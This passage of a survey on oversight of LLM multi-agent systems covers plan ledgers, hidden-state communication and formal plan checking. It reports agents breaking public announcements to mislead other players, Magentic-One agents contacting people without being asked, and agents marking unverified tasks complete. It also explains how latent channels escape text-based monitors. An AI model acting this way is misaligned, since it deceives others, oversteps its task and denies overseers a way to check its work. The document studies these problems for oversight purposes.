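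Fourney and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify the errors in the logs. The most common problem was that agents kept repeating actions that didn't work, even though the coordinator answers a question about repetition in its progress ledger at every step. The second most common was marking tasks as complete without checking the results properly. An entry such as "request satisfied" is the model's own judgement and may be wrong. These results come from GPT-4o and o1-preview, and newer models may well answer the five questions more accurately.

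### CoELA's memory and its goal

In *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) tested their system, CoELA, with only the memory module removed. CoELA has no central coordinator. Two agents of equal rank share household jobs in a simulator, where sending a message takes time.

CoELA's memory holds a map, task progress, information about each agent, the most recent actions and messages, and procedures for carrying out plans. Without the memory module, the agents needed nearly twice as many steps to finish.

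The agents still had their goal, because every prompt includes it separately from the descriptions retrieved from memory. The goal starts as a formal list, with entries such as *ON(plate, dinnertable): 2*, meaning that two plates must end up on the dinner table, and a template turns the list into words. Zhang and colleagues' test therefore seems to have measured how much worse the agents do when they forget where things are and what has already been done, which in BDI terms are beliefs. CoELA's goal would be explicit even without its memory module, for the same reason that the user's task is explicit in MechAgents.

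Having the goal in every prompt didn't guarantee success either. In one failure, the model miscounted the objects it still had to move, even though its prompt described the goal and the progress so far. An observer who saw only the agent's behaviour might have concluded that it was pursuing a different goal.

### Plans in files

Systems that work for hours need to store their plans outside the context. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent splits a question among several subagents. The company's 2025 description, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, says the lead agent saves its plan to memory before it begins, because the system cuts off a context that grows beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan might otherwise be lost.

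The lead agent also writes each subagent an objective, an answer format, and advice on tools and sources. The instruction "Order a chocolate cake for ten from Hill Street Bakery" has no such objective. If it ended with "so that a child with a nut allergy can eat it safely", a worker agent would know to check for nuts before accepting a substitute.

Coding agents store their plans in similar ways. Anthropic describes an early system in which one agent turned a product description into a task list and another built the features one at a time, leaving files for the next session. A later version has a planner, a generator that builds, and an evaluator. InfoQ (2026) quotes a developer, Artem Bredikhin, on why such records are necessary: "every new context window is amnesia".

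Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature of the company's coding tool in which a lead agent coordinates several teammates. The feature keeps a task list on the user's computer. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and can't start until the tasks it depends on are done. The list remains after the session ends, so the team can resume it later. Messages between agents go into a separate file for each agent.

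The user can have a teammate write a plan before it changes anything. The teammate then sends the lead a request for approval, which the software approves immediately, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate still needs the usual permissions to edit files and run commands, and developers can add checks that stop a task from being marked as completed. But by default, no person or agent has to compare the written plan with the goal.

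*MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a stricter record for a team of agents that does mathematical research. Each entry has an identifier, a task, an owner and a status. Software continually checks that the entries are complete and consistent, for example that every pending task has an owner. This makes it easier to find out who was supposed to do what. But none of the four fields records the task's purpose, so an entry could pass every check even if it described the wrong task.

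### What a written record adds

A written plan can outlast a call, a session or a change of model. People can also read it without access to the model's weights or activations.

The same system can succeed on one run and fail on the next with identical input, so developers often have to compare several runs, which makes it hard to read everything. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *InconLens*, interviewed five developers about this and built a tool that lines up runs by what the agents had found out at each stage. The developers wanted summaries but also insisted on being able to go back to the raw logs.

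The opening plan may also omit things the agents later decide to do. During some of Magentic-One's tasks, the agents tried to recruit people to help by posting on social media, emailing textbook authors and, once, drafting a freedom of information request, although the users' requests gave little reason to expect this. The attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary accounts or tools, or because a human observer stopped them.

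Written plans are also easy to correct. If the ledger entry for a guest is "doesn't like nuts", the parent can change it to "is allergic to nuts", and every later call that includes the ledger will contain the correction.

We can't tell from the ledger alone whether it determines what the agent does. Suppose the ledger lists safety as the top priority, and the coordinator orders from Mill Lane, which is both the safest bakery and the cheapest. The order fits the ledger, but it would be the same if the model had chosen on price alone. We could settle the question for a BDI agent by reading its program, but an LLM agent's ledger is only one part of a long context and may have little effect on the model's choices.

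A written reason can also influence what the agent does next even if it wrongly explains what the agent has already done, as with the party planner's explanation for choosing Station Road.

### Private plans and public announcements

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents write in private with what they tell others and what they do. Groups of five agents played six games, each for ten rounds. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan stating the action it intended to take, what it would announce and how it would react to the others. The agents then made public announcements one after another. Finally, each agent saw all the announcements and its own private plan, and chose an action, which did not have to match what it had announced.

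In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, the five agents split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner and costs $8, and a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. The payoff of diner i is

uᵢ = value of i's dish − (total bill)/5

If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner gets 5 − 10/5 = $3. If one diner switches to the expensive dish, the bill rises to $16, so that diner gets 10 − 16/5 = $6.80 and the other four get $1.80 each. A diner always gets more by ordering the expensive dish, but if all five do so, each gets only $2. An agent can therefore gain by persuading the others to order cheaply and then ordering the expensive dish itself.

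The table covers groups in which all five agents used the same model. The first figure in each cell is the share of decisions in which an agent broke its announcement. The figure in brackets, derived from Shi and colleagues' detailed breakdown, is the share of these broken announcements that already differed from the agent's private plan.

| Game | What each agent decides | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
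|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | Go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go, or stay at home | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not; everyone loses if nobody does | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | How many fish to take from a lake that can collapse | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
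| Public Goods | How many tokens to put into a shared pool | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | How much effort to make when the lowest effort sets the reward | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Overall, the agents broke their announcements in 49% of decisions, and 79% of the broken announcements already differed from the private plan. The share varies widely. (Shi and colleagues' summary puts it above 96% for GPT-5.2 in the El Farol game, but their breakdown gives 32%.)

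Agents that didn't do what they announced didn't always hurt the other players. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so nearly every agent got the full $3. The GPT-5.2 agents went against their announcements almost as often, but they all ordered the expensive dish and got $2 each.

### Why the private plans were more informative

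Three of the games offer only two actions, so in those games an agent whose announcement differs from both its plan and its action must have acted as it planned. This makes it possible to calculate how often the plan and the announcement each matched the action. Averaged over the three games and three models, the private plan matched 82% of the time and the announcement 37%, so predicting the opposite of each announcement would have been more accurate than believing it.

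Agents addressed their announcements to players they might want to mislead, but they wrote their plans after reading in the prompt that nobody else in the game would see them. An inspector who has to choose between the two should therefore generally read an agent's private notes before its messages to other agents.

Believing the messages could lower an agent's earnings. When one Llama agent joined four Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma, it earned an average of $0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged $2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treated them as non-binding. But when two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned more.

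The private plan didn't always predict the action better than the announcement did. For GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, the plan matched the action only 54% of the time, compared with 71% for the announcement. A plan that didn't match may still have been true when the agent wrote it, because the agent didn't yet know what the others would announce. An agent could reasonably change its mind after two others promised to volunteer. The plan might even have included that change, since the prompt asked how the agent would react to the others, but Shi and colleagues compared only the intended action with the final one.

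The prompt's design probably increased the agreement between plans and actions. The prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. It also included the agent's plan again just before the final choice. All the groups followed this procedure, so the experiment can't show how often the agents would have taken the same actions without rereading their plans. Shi and colleagues warn that a private plan is text the model generated and may not faithfully reflect the process that produced the action.

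It's also unclear which text in a real coordinator corresponds to these private plans. Magentic-One's plan is visible to its workers, so it is partly a message to them. The closest equivalent may be the reasoning a model writes before its answer. OpenAI and Anthropic don't show this reasoning to developers in full.

### How much a written plan proves

Written plans are arguably adequate evidence of an agent's goals, since they predicted most of the actions in the two-option games. Reasoning text can also strongly affect what a model does later. In the hangman games, keeping it in the context usually let models stick to their secret word. A coordinator depends on its ledger in a similar way after a reset like Magentic-One's.

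This argument is weaker for decisions a model makes within a single call. The model can choose Hill Street without writing down why, so the reason it states may be only one of several, or simply a plausible one. The hidden-behaviour models built by Sheshadri and colleagues were trained to deny what they did, which shows that what a model says about itself can be false. Ordinary coordinators have had no such training, but the reasons they give could still be incomplete without any intent to deceive.

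Researchers can test this by changing one detail and recording both the decision and the stated reason. For example, they could run the party planner 100 times with Hill Street as the cheapest bakery, and another 100 times with only Hill Street's price raised. If Hill Street gets 90 orders at the low price and 50 at the high one, the price made a difference in about 40 cases. If the planner mentions price in only 10 of its 200 explanations, its explanations must usually leave out something that affected the choice. Shi and colleagues' comparison of plans with actions can't reveal this omission, because a plan can predict an action correctly but give the wrong reason for it.

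The parent can often judge a written plan without knowing the reason for it. If the plan is to order from a kitchen that handles nuts, the parent can reject it. The parent needs to know the reason when the plan no longer applies and the coordinator has to replace it without asking.

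## Agents that exchange hidden states instead of text

SMART-LLM, MechAgents and Magentic-One pass text from one call to the next, though the text may leave out the reasons for a choice. In some experimental systems, an agent passes its internal vectors directly to the next agent instead. Agiollo and Omicini's description fits these systems best, because a plan can influence the answer without any agent writing it down.

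### How LatentMAS passes on a plan

The main example is LatentMAS, which Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) present in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*. It uses several copies of one model. In the sequential version, a planner works out how to answer a question, a critic evaluates the plan, a refiner improves it and a solver writes the answer. If the question were the parent's request for a birthday party, the team would work as follows:

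1. The planner receives the request and its role instructions as text. The model processes them layer by layer and ends with a vector h in the final layer.
2. An ordinary model would use h to choose a token. LatentMAS converts h into an input vector e and feeds it back into the first layer:

   e = hW_a, with W_a ≈ W_out⁺W_in

W_in is the table of input embeddings, W_out turns final vectors into scores for each token, and W_out⁺ is the closest thing W_out has to an inverse. The conversion is meant to make e resemble the embeddings that the first layer normally receives. The planner repeats this process for a fixed number of "latent steps"; Zou and colleagues got the best results with 40 to 80. The program then copies the planner's key-value states from every layer and puts them in front of the critic's own, so the critic can refer back to the planner's prompt and latent steps as if it had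 processed them itself. The critic reads the request and its own instructions, runs its own latent steps and passes all the accumulated states to the refiner, which does the same for the solver. Finally, the solver reads the request, refers back to the accumulated states and writes the orders, which are the first text that any of the agents has produced.

In the hierarchical version, a maths agent, a science agent and a code agent work on the question separately, and a summariser combines their results.

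The states that LatentMAS passes on include latent steps that, unlike the states in a prompt cache, correspond to no text. In the earlier notation for two calls, the second reply r₂ depends on the first call's activations a₁ as well as its own context x₂. However, the latent steps involve no random choice of tokens, so the planner's prompt and the weights still determine its states, and anyone who has both can recompute those states but cannot read them.

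The parent's goal remains explicit because every agent's prompt contains the request. The planner's contribution, such as a decision to use Hill Street because of its nut-free kitchen, exists only as vectors. LatentMAS has what Zou and colleagues call a "latent working memory", which they designed to hold vectors, so the missing text is not due to a missing memory module.

### Accuracy, tokens and speed

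Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine benchmarks in maths, science, medicine, common sense and programming. They used Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and ran a smaller set of tests with Llama 3. These are the average differences they report:

| Comparison | Sequential team | Hierarchical team |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, compared with a single model | +14.6% | +13.3% |
| Accuracy, compared with a text-based team | +2.8% | +4.6% |
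| Output tokens, compared with a text-based team | −70.8% | −83.7% |
| Speed, compared with a text-based team | 4 times as fast | 4.3 times as fast |

The paper's abstract emphasises a 14.6% advantage over a single model, but most of that comes from using a team at all. The advantage over text-based teams is smaller and hard to reconstruct. Averaging the differences in the detailed Qwen3 results gives about 1.5 percentage points for sequential teams and 0.8 for hierarchical ones. The savings in tokens and time are much larger and appear on every benchmark.

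Zou and colleagues also calculate that latent steps can be 236 to 471 times more efficient than text, depending on the model. This figure comes from a theorem rather than a measurement. They assume that a hidden state with d dimensions combines d independent features, each of which is positive, negative or absent. That allows 3ᵈ different states, and a text of n tokens from a vocabulary of size V can distinguish only Vⁿ cases, so matching one latent step takes

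n = d × log 3 / log V

tokens. For the smallest Qwen3 model, d is 2,560 and V is about 152,000, which gives 236. This is an upper limit on what a latent step could express if the assumption holds. It doesn't show how much of that capacity a model uses.

### Attempts to reproduce the gains

Besides communicating with each other, the agents in a team have role instructions and additional context that a single model lacks. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *LatentLens* by adding a version in which the last agent could refer back to the earlier agents' prompts but not to any latent steps. The table shows average accuracy on seven of the original benchmarks, with 20 latent steps per agent.

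| Version | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 77.06% | 79.14% |
| Team prompts, no latent steps | 79.16% | 81.64% |
| LatentMAS | 72.92% | 64.20% |
| LatentMAS with zeros as the latent inputs | 78.93% | 82.59% |
| Text-based team | 80.56% | 82.99% |

The prompts alone improved on the single model, but adding latent steps made the results worse. The drop was largest in programming, where Qwen3-8B's score on one benchmark fell from 81.71% to 29.88%. Much of this model's drop came from the conversion matrix W_a, which didn't bring the vectors close to real input embeddings. Leaving out W_a raised the average to 81.47%, still no better than using no latent steps. Qwen3-4B doesn't have this problem, yet its accuracy fell from 79.45% with one latent step to 64.29% with 80 steps.

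These results contradict those of Zou and colleagues, who found that W_a helped, as did more steps up to a point. Yang and colleagues ran their main comparison with one random seed, while Zou and colleagues tuned their settings and averaged three runs. Qwen3-4B working alone also scored 47.7% on medical questions in the original paper but 68.0% in the reproduction, so some of the original advantage over single models may come from a weak baseline.

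### Whether the receiving agent uses the message

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether it matters which hidden states an agent receives. Just before the last agent answered, they replaced the states it was due to receive with states from a different question. If the original states had conveyed a useful plan, accuracy should have dropped.

On standard benchmarks, the last agent needed well-formed hidden states, but it made little difference which question they came from. In seven comparisons with Qwen3 models, states from the right question raised the score by at most about 1.5 points over states from another question. On the medical questions, replacing all the states with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while replacing them with another question's states lowered it by only 0.4.

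The result was very different when the last agent needed information that only an earlier agent had. Cheng and colleagues gave the earlier agent four invented facts, each linking a made-up name to a made-up word, and asked the last agent which name went with a given word. With the right states, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With states that contained irrelevant facts, it answered 23% to 25% correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. When the states contained another question's facts, about 64% of its answers matched those facts instead. Similar tests on four other models also showed large effects.

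These experiments, which use real language models but artificial facts, show that hidden states can convey a specific requirement that no agent has written down. If the planner alone knew about the nut allergy, the solver could learn of it this way. But an accuracy gain on an ordinary benchmark, where every agent can read the question, is poor evidence of such a transfer.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, split the effect of a message into the change in accuracy from receiving a message about a different problem, compared with no message, and the further change from receiving the right one. On 60 competition maths problems, a message about a different problem raised the accuracy of LatentMAS with Qwen3-4B by 8.33 points, and the right message added 6.67, for a total gain of 15. On easier maths problems, the same model lost 6.17 points with a message about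 a different problem and regained 5.17 with the right one, for a net loss of 1 point. The samples are small, and with Qwen3-8B both effects on the easier problems changed direction.

### What researchers have read from the states

Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode" for inspecting LatentMAS. Each agent runs its latent steps as usual and separately writes a text reply from the same starting context. The next agent receives only the latent version. Zou and colleagues checked the text replies by hand for 100 maths questions. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the team's final answer was correct, and contained an error in 18 of the 20 cases where the final answer was wrong.

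They conclude that the text is a reliable probe of the latent steps. But the text is a second attempt at the same job rather than a translation of the vectors, and a difficult question is likely to cause errors in both. In one of their examples, the question was how much a set of toys costs, including a doll. The planner's debug text had a step for calculating the doll's cost. In its own debug text, the critic restated the plan without mentioning the doll, then criticised the planner for overlooking how the doll's cost had to be worked out. An overseer can't tell from this whether the planner's vectors included that step. Debug mode also requires the agents to write text, which LatentMAS was meant to avoid.

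Yang and colleagues trained linear probes on the states themselves, using graduate-level science questions. The probes had to identify whether a question was about physics, chemistry or biology, and then its subfield. The scores below are F1 scores for the planner with Qwen3-8B, averaged over the categories. F1 penalises both missed cases and false positives, and a perfect score is 100.

| States the probe could use | Field | Subfield |
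|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 6 |
| LatentMAS, first state | 89 | 47 |
| LatentMAS, first 20 states | 62 | 23 |
| Text-based team, first 20 states | 95 | 62 |

The first state comes from reading the prompt, before any latent step. As latent steps accumulated, the probes became less accurate at identifying even the topic, while in the text-based team they became more accurate. This counts against the idea that each latent step is worth hundreds of tokens, although a linear probe may miss information that the next agent could use.

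*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* reports almost perfect accuracy in recovering which task a team of four agents was working on and which role each agent had. Both are probably obvious from the agents' prompts. Information about whether an answer was correct was also present, but a single model working alone contained just as much of it. In *HyLaT* (2026), a system whose agents exchange both vectors and text, the vectors clustered by subject without training on subject labels.

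None of these studies recovered a plan, a reason or an objection. *LatentRAG* (2026) comes closer by training a model to reconstruct its search queries and reasoning in words from its latent steps, but it uses a single agent with a search tool, not a team. *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* proves that, under certain assumptions, the hidden "thoughts" two agents share can be separated from those private to one of them, but this statistical separation doesn't show what the thoughts mean.

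### Later systems and how widely people use them

LatentMAS needs no training, but its agents must be compatible copies of a model. Several later systems try to remove such limits or send less data. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) uses a small trained adapter to translate one model's key-value states for another and send only information the second model doesn't already have. In early experiments with agents that had different contexts, this was 8.5 times as fast as exchanging text and produced 23% more exactly correct answers. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a system that sends the states of a single layer.

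Not all of these channels carry specific information. Cheng and colleagues repeated their invented-facts test on Cache-to-Cache, an earlier system that also translates states between different models, and detected no transfer of the facts. KVComm, which sends only some of the layers, conveyed a little. The last agent got about 32% right, compared with 23% when it received the wrong facts.

In *Beyond tokens*, Liu (2026) surveys eighteen methods of this kind but gives no figures for their use outside research. The methods need access to both models' internals, which in practice means models with public weights. A developer who uses a commercial model through an ordinary text interface can't insert another agent's states into it, though the company that runs the model could. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) call their system a "feasibility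 study".

### A learned strategy that persists

Tang (2025), in *Learning Evolving Latent Strategies for Multi-Agent Language Systems Without Model Fine-Tuning*, describes a variant in which the vectors last beyond a single task. Five agents with different priorities, such as reaching a target or avoiding risk, try to persuade a sixth agent how to move across a 10-by-10 grid. Each of the five has a strategy vector z, stored outside the language model. After every move, the agent writes a reflection on what happened. The program turns this reflection into a vector and updates the strategy:

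zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + η f(reflection, reward)

Here η sets the size of the update, and f combines the reflection with the reward the agent received. A decoder then turns z into words describing a style of persuasion, and the program adds those words to the agent's next prompt.

Unlike LatentMAS, this system has a lasting memory, and the model receives the strategy as text. A person can read that text, but it may leave out much of what the vector encodes. Over 50 updates the vectors changed quickly and then settled, which Tang takes as a sign of stable strategies. Tang didn't test the system without the vectors, so the experiment doesn't show that they improved the agents' decisions. The vectors are also not the model's own activations, so the results are little evidence of what hidden states can convey.

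### What an overseer loses and keeps

Suppose the planner proposes Hill Street, the critic objects that its kitchen handles nuts, and the refiner ignores the objection. The parent could find the objection in a text-based team's transcript, but with LatentMAS would see only the original request, the four role descriptions and an order to Hill Street. The parent could still tell how the work was divided, but only because LatentMAS fixes each agent's role in its prompt. If a coordinator assigned tasks through hidden states, the parent couldn't read the assignments either.

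Software that checks messages between agents has the same difficulty. *LatBridge* (2026), a paper on replacing one model in a latent team with another, warns that text-only moderation tools may be unable to inspect such messages and recommends human oversight of important actions. Liu recommends combining the vectors with a short text message where people need to audit the system. But the text might describe a nut-free cake while the vectors favour the cheapest one, so Liu adds that developers need a way to link the two.

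The overseer can still inspect the final orders and the agents' actions in the outside world, and can save the states for experiments like those of Cheng and colleagues. For example, a researcher could run the planner once with the nut allergy in its prompt and once without it, then give each set of states to a solver whose own prompt doesn't mention nuts. If the solver reliably chose a nut-free bakery only with the first set, the states must have conveyed the requirement. This test would work even if nobody could translate the vectors into words.

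## Checking a plan against its intended goal

An overseer who can't read how a coordinator agent arrived at a plan can still check the plan. But "Is this plan right?" combines three separate questions. For the dimly lit room, they are:

1. Can the robots carry out the plan? They can't if it sends Robot 1 to switch off the lamp, because Robot 1 can't work switches.
2. Would the plan achieve the written goal? A plan that only closes the laptop is easy to carry out, but the TV stays off.
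3. Is the written goal the one the user intended? If the user wanted every lamp off and the written goal mentions only one, a plan can achieve that goal and still leave the room too bright.

Software with an accurate model of the room can test whether a plan will run and what it will achieve. That model doesn't include the user's intention, so someone has to compare the intention with the written goal.

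### A plan that leaves the lamp on

A formal check needs a specification, which states what must hold for a plan to count as correct. It also needs a plan that a program can read, and a model of what each action requires and changes. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses the standard definition of a planning task:

Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩

S is the set of possible states and A is the set of actions. The function γ gives the state that results from taking an action in a given state, and is undefined if the action is impossible there. The task starts in state s₀, and G is the set of states that satisfy the goal. A plan passes if γ is defined at every step and the last state is in G. In that paper's tests, the language models see the task only in ordinary English, but their plans are checked against a formal version.

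Suppose the specification for the dimly lit room is {laptop closed, TV on, lamp off}. In the action model, a robot with the right skill can close an open laptop or flip a switch, and each action changes one object and nothing else. The program starts from the initial state and applies the plan's actions in order:

| Step | Laptop | TV | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Open | Off | On |
| Robot 1 closes the laptop | Closed | Off | On |
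| Robot 2 switches on the TV | Closed | On | On |

Both actions are possible, so the robots can carry out the plan. But the lamp is still on in the last row, so the check fails and can report which condition was missed. If we delete "lamp off" from the specification and run the same plan again, the last row is the same, but the plan passes because both remaining conditions hold.

Three facts with two values each give eight possible states. One of them satisfies the full specification, and two satisfy the shorter one. Removing a condition can only add to the states that count as success, so every plan that passed before will still pass.

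The check didn't use the coordinator's activations or reasons, and would have given the same result if a person had written the plan. Agiollo and Omicini's objection to implicit intentions therefore doesn't apply to the plan itself. The result's usefulness depends on who wrote the specification. If the user wrote "lamp off", the check catches a coordinator that overlooked the lamp, but if that coordinator wrote the specification too, the lamp is missing from both and the plan passes.

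The action model can also be wrong, especially when the actions are jobs for LLM agents. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues (2026) had a conventional planner direct LLM agents that booked a trip. They distinguish bookings that fail, which the system can retry, from bookings that succeed but violate the plan. A worker agent that orders the right cake for the wrong day would make the second kind of mistake. Their system audits the state after each booking, updates the planner's records and replans if necessary. However, Daneshi and colleagues warn that the system depends on agents to report the state of the world, and these agents make mistakes too. If an agent wrongly reports that the lamp is off, even a correct specification won't help.

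### Turning a request into a specification

Most users won't write a specification in a formal language, so developers often have a language model translate the request. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing what LLM agents may do, describes this translation as the main bottleneck. On Planetarium, a benchmark the review cites for translating English into the planning language PDDL, GPT-4o's output was valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best model with extra training reached 34.2%.

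These figures come from one benchmark and an old model, and Dantas and colleagues give them their lowest rating for certainty. Newer models may do much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that the leading models now compete with the best dedicated planning software, but better planning doesn't correct a wrong goal.

Planetarium can check whether a translation preserves a request's meaning because it has a correct translation of each request and a test of whether two translations are equivalent. As *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out, Planetarium covers only three classical planning domains. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) applied this test in three domains and used structural evaluation in three others that the test didn't support. Household requests have no reference translation to compare against.

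Some goals can't be translated correctly into a formal language. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) collected 90 goals from a company's employees, most of whom had never worked with PDDL. Half of the goals can't be expressed in PDDL, but the researchers chose that split, so it doesn't show how common such goals are. Similarly, if the model of a room has facts about lamps but none about brightness, the formal goal can't be "dimly lit" and has to name particular lamps instead.

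### Checks that the planner writes

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, in which the coordinator splits a task into subtasks and writes an instruction, named inputs and outputs, and a set of tests for each one. Some tests are short Python programs, and others are sentences for an LLM to judge. For the birthday cake, a Python test could confirm that the delivery date is Saturday, and an LLM could judge whether the kitchen is nut-free.

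A worker agent then does the subtask and has to pass every test. If it fails one, it gets an explanation and tries again, up to three times by default. If it still fails, the planner receives a record of what happened and writes a new plan. The worker agents never see the user's original request, so they rely on the planner to include everything important in the instructions and tests.

One of the problems was to find a number x that never solves

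(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

for any value of a. Collecting the terms with a gives a(x⁴ − 3x² − 4) + (x⁴ + x³ − 2x²) = 0. The first bracket is zero when x is 2 or −2, so a drops out. For x = 2 the second bracket is 16 and the equation never holds, so 2 is a correct answer. For x = −2 the second bracket is also zero, and the equation always holds. A worker agent gave both numbers. An LLM judge with no special test accepted −2, but VeriMAP's planner had supplied the original equation and a Python test, which caught the mistake.

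Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a similar team that used a generic LLM judge. The planner was GPT-4.1, and the workers and judges were the smaller GPT-4o mini. VeriMAP solved 41.2% of the olympiad maths problems and 40.5% of a set of hard programming tasks, while the other team solved 29.0% and 28.4%. GPT-4.1 working alone with the same tools solved 40.8% and 36.5%. VeriMAP's structured inputs and outputs may account for some of its advantage over the other team, which didn't have them. VeriMAP did worse than the other team on questions about news articles when o3 or Claude Sonnet 4 was the planner.

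The errors that got through are more revealing. All the figures here are percentages of all tasks:

| Tasks | Checks | Wrong results | Wrong results that passed | Correct results that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad maths | VeriMAP | 58.8% | 55.4% | 1.0% |
| Olympiad maths | Generic judge | 71.0% | 65.4% | 1.4% |
| Hard programming | VeriMAP | 59.5% | 23.0% | 21.6% |
| Hard programming | Generic judge | 71.6% | 71.6% | 0.0% |

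(Xu and colleagues don't say what their error percentages are shares of. This reading fits most of their results, but not those of the generic judge on an easier programming test.)

On the maths problems, about 94% of VeriMAP's wrong answers had passed its own tests, partly because the system keeps trying until an answer passes. The wrong answers that remain are therefore mostly ones its tests can't detect. On the programming problems, VeriMAP's tests rejected more than half of the wrong results, but also a lot of correct code.

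VeriMAP tests whether each result meets a written goal, and its Python tests also catch outputs that the next agent couldn't use. It has no step to check whether the planner's criteria match what the user wanted.

### An LLM planner with symbolic agents

Another option is to restrict what the worker agents can do, so that each of their steps is sound. In *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir (2026) tried this with a logic puzzle about who lives in which of four houses, with which pet, drink and colour. They divided the clues among three agents, none of which could solve the puzzle alone. An LLM planner saw the remaining possibilities, but not the clues, and chose which agent to consult about which part of the puzzle.

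In one version, the agents were symbolic programs that could rule out a possibility only if their own clues justified it. In the others, they were LLMs instructed, either in English or in the style of the logic language Prolog, to use only their own clues. Afterwards, a program replayed each run to check whether the agents' clues supported their conclusions.

| Agents | Rounds | Rounds with progress | Unjustified eliminations | Solved |
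|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs, English clues | 48 | 13 | 4 | Yes |
| LLMs, Prolog-style clues | 40 | 14 | 12 | Yes |
| Symbolic programs | 31 | 5 | 0 | No |

The symbolic agents made no mistakes, but the planner kept sending them similar questions that led nowhere. The LLM agents solved the puzzle partly by drawing conclusions their clues didn't support. For example, an agent that knows only that the fish isn't in the yellow house has no grounds for ruling out a dog in the fourth house. The dog is in the third house, so this guess would be right, and checking the final answer would not reveal that the agent had guessed.

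Osama and colleagues blame the planner for the symbolic agents' failure. Letting it ask about several parts of the puzzle at once didn't help. But they tried only one puzzle and didn't report replacing the LLM with a simple rule, such as consulting the three agents in turn. Without this comparison, it's hard to tell how much the LLM's choices contributed to the failure.

They also say that the symbolic version found the full solution once they added verification of the planner's steps, Prolog-style prompts and a review of the plan. They treat this as an exploratory extension and don't report results for each addition separately, so we don't know how much step verification or plan review helps on its own.

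The replay shows whether each step was allowed, and the comparison with the known solution shows whether the team reached the written goal. The puzzle has only one solution, so the intended goal was not open to interpretation.

### Guaranteeing that agents don't get stuck

Agents can also fail by waiting for each other, which is called a deadlock. If the booking agent won't reserve the hall until the payment agent has paid, and the payment agent won't pay until there is a reservation, neither will ever act. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a way to rule out deadlocks in advance.

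A message sequence chart shows each agent as a vertical line and each message as an arrow between two lines. In the ZipperGen system, a developer describes the whole team's workflow in one program based on such charts, and software then derives a separate program for each agent. Where one agent decides what happens next, the software adds messages that send its decision to the other agents involved. In one workflow, a planner decides whether a plan needs a human review. The agent that writes the final summary needs this decision to determine whether to wait for the reviewer's comments.

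Bollig and colleagues prove that any partial run of these programs can continue to completion, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof. The result covers workflows whose loops eventually end, but it doesn't guarantee that an LLM will return an answer. The derived programs also preserve the order of events, so a workflow can ensure that no agent orders a cake before the parent approves it.

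None of this depends on what the messages contain. Bollig and colleagues illustrate the difference with a test in which language models wrote the workflows themselves. The workflow had to calculate

(2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3/(3 − x)

for x = 2 and x = 3. With x = 2 the answer is −7. With x = 3 the last term would require dividing by zero, and for this case the researchers had defined the whole result as 0. GPT-4.1 wrote ten workflows, five for each value. All ten passed ZipperGen's checks on the first attempt and ran to the end, but only six gave the right answer. The other four had replaced just the last term with 0, which gives −10. Since this mistake matters only when x = 3, GPT-4.1 got four of those five runs wrong.

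ZipperGen's guarantee therefore partly covers whether agents can carry out a plan, but not whether the plan achieves the written goal or whether that goal is the intended one.

### Checking each commitment of a robot team

The verifier that Tang and colleagues built for industrial robots checks each proposed change to the stored record of tasks and commitments. A proposal p, which might assign a task, postpone it or repair part of the plan, must meet all six parts of this condition:

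Ω(p) = Ω_dep ∧ Ω_cap ∧ Ω_eng ∧ Ω_temp ∧ Ω_res ∧ Ω_bd

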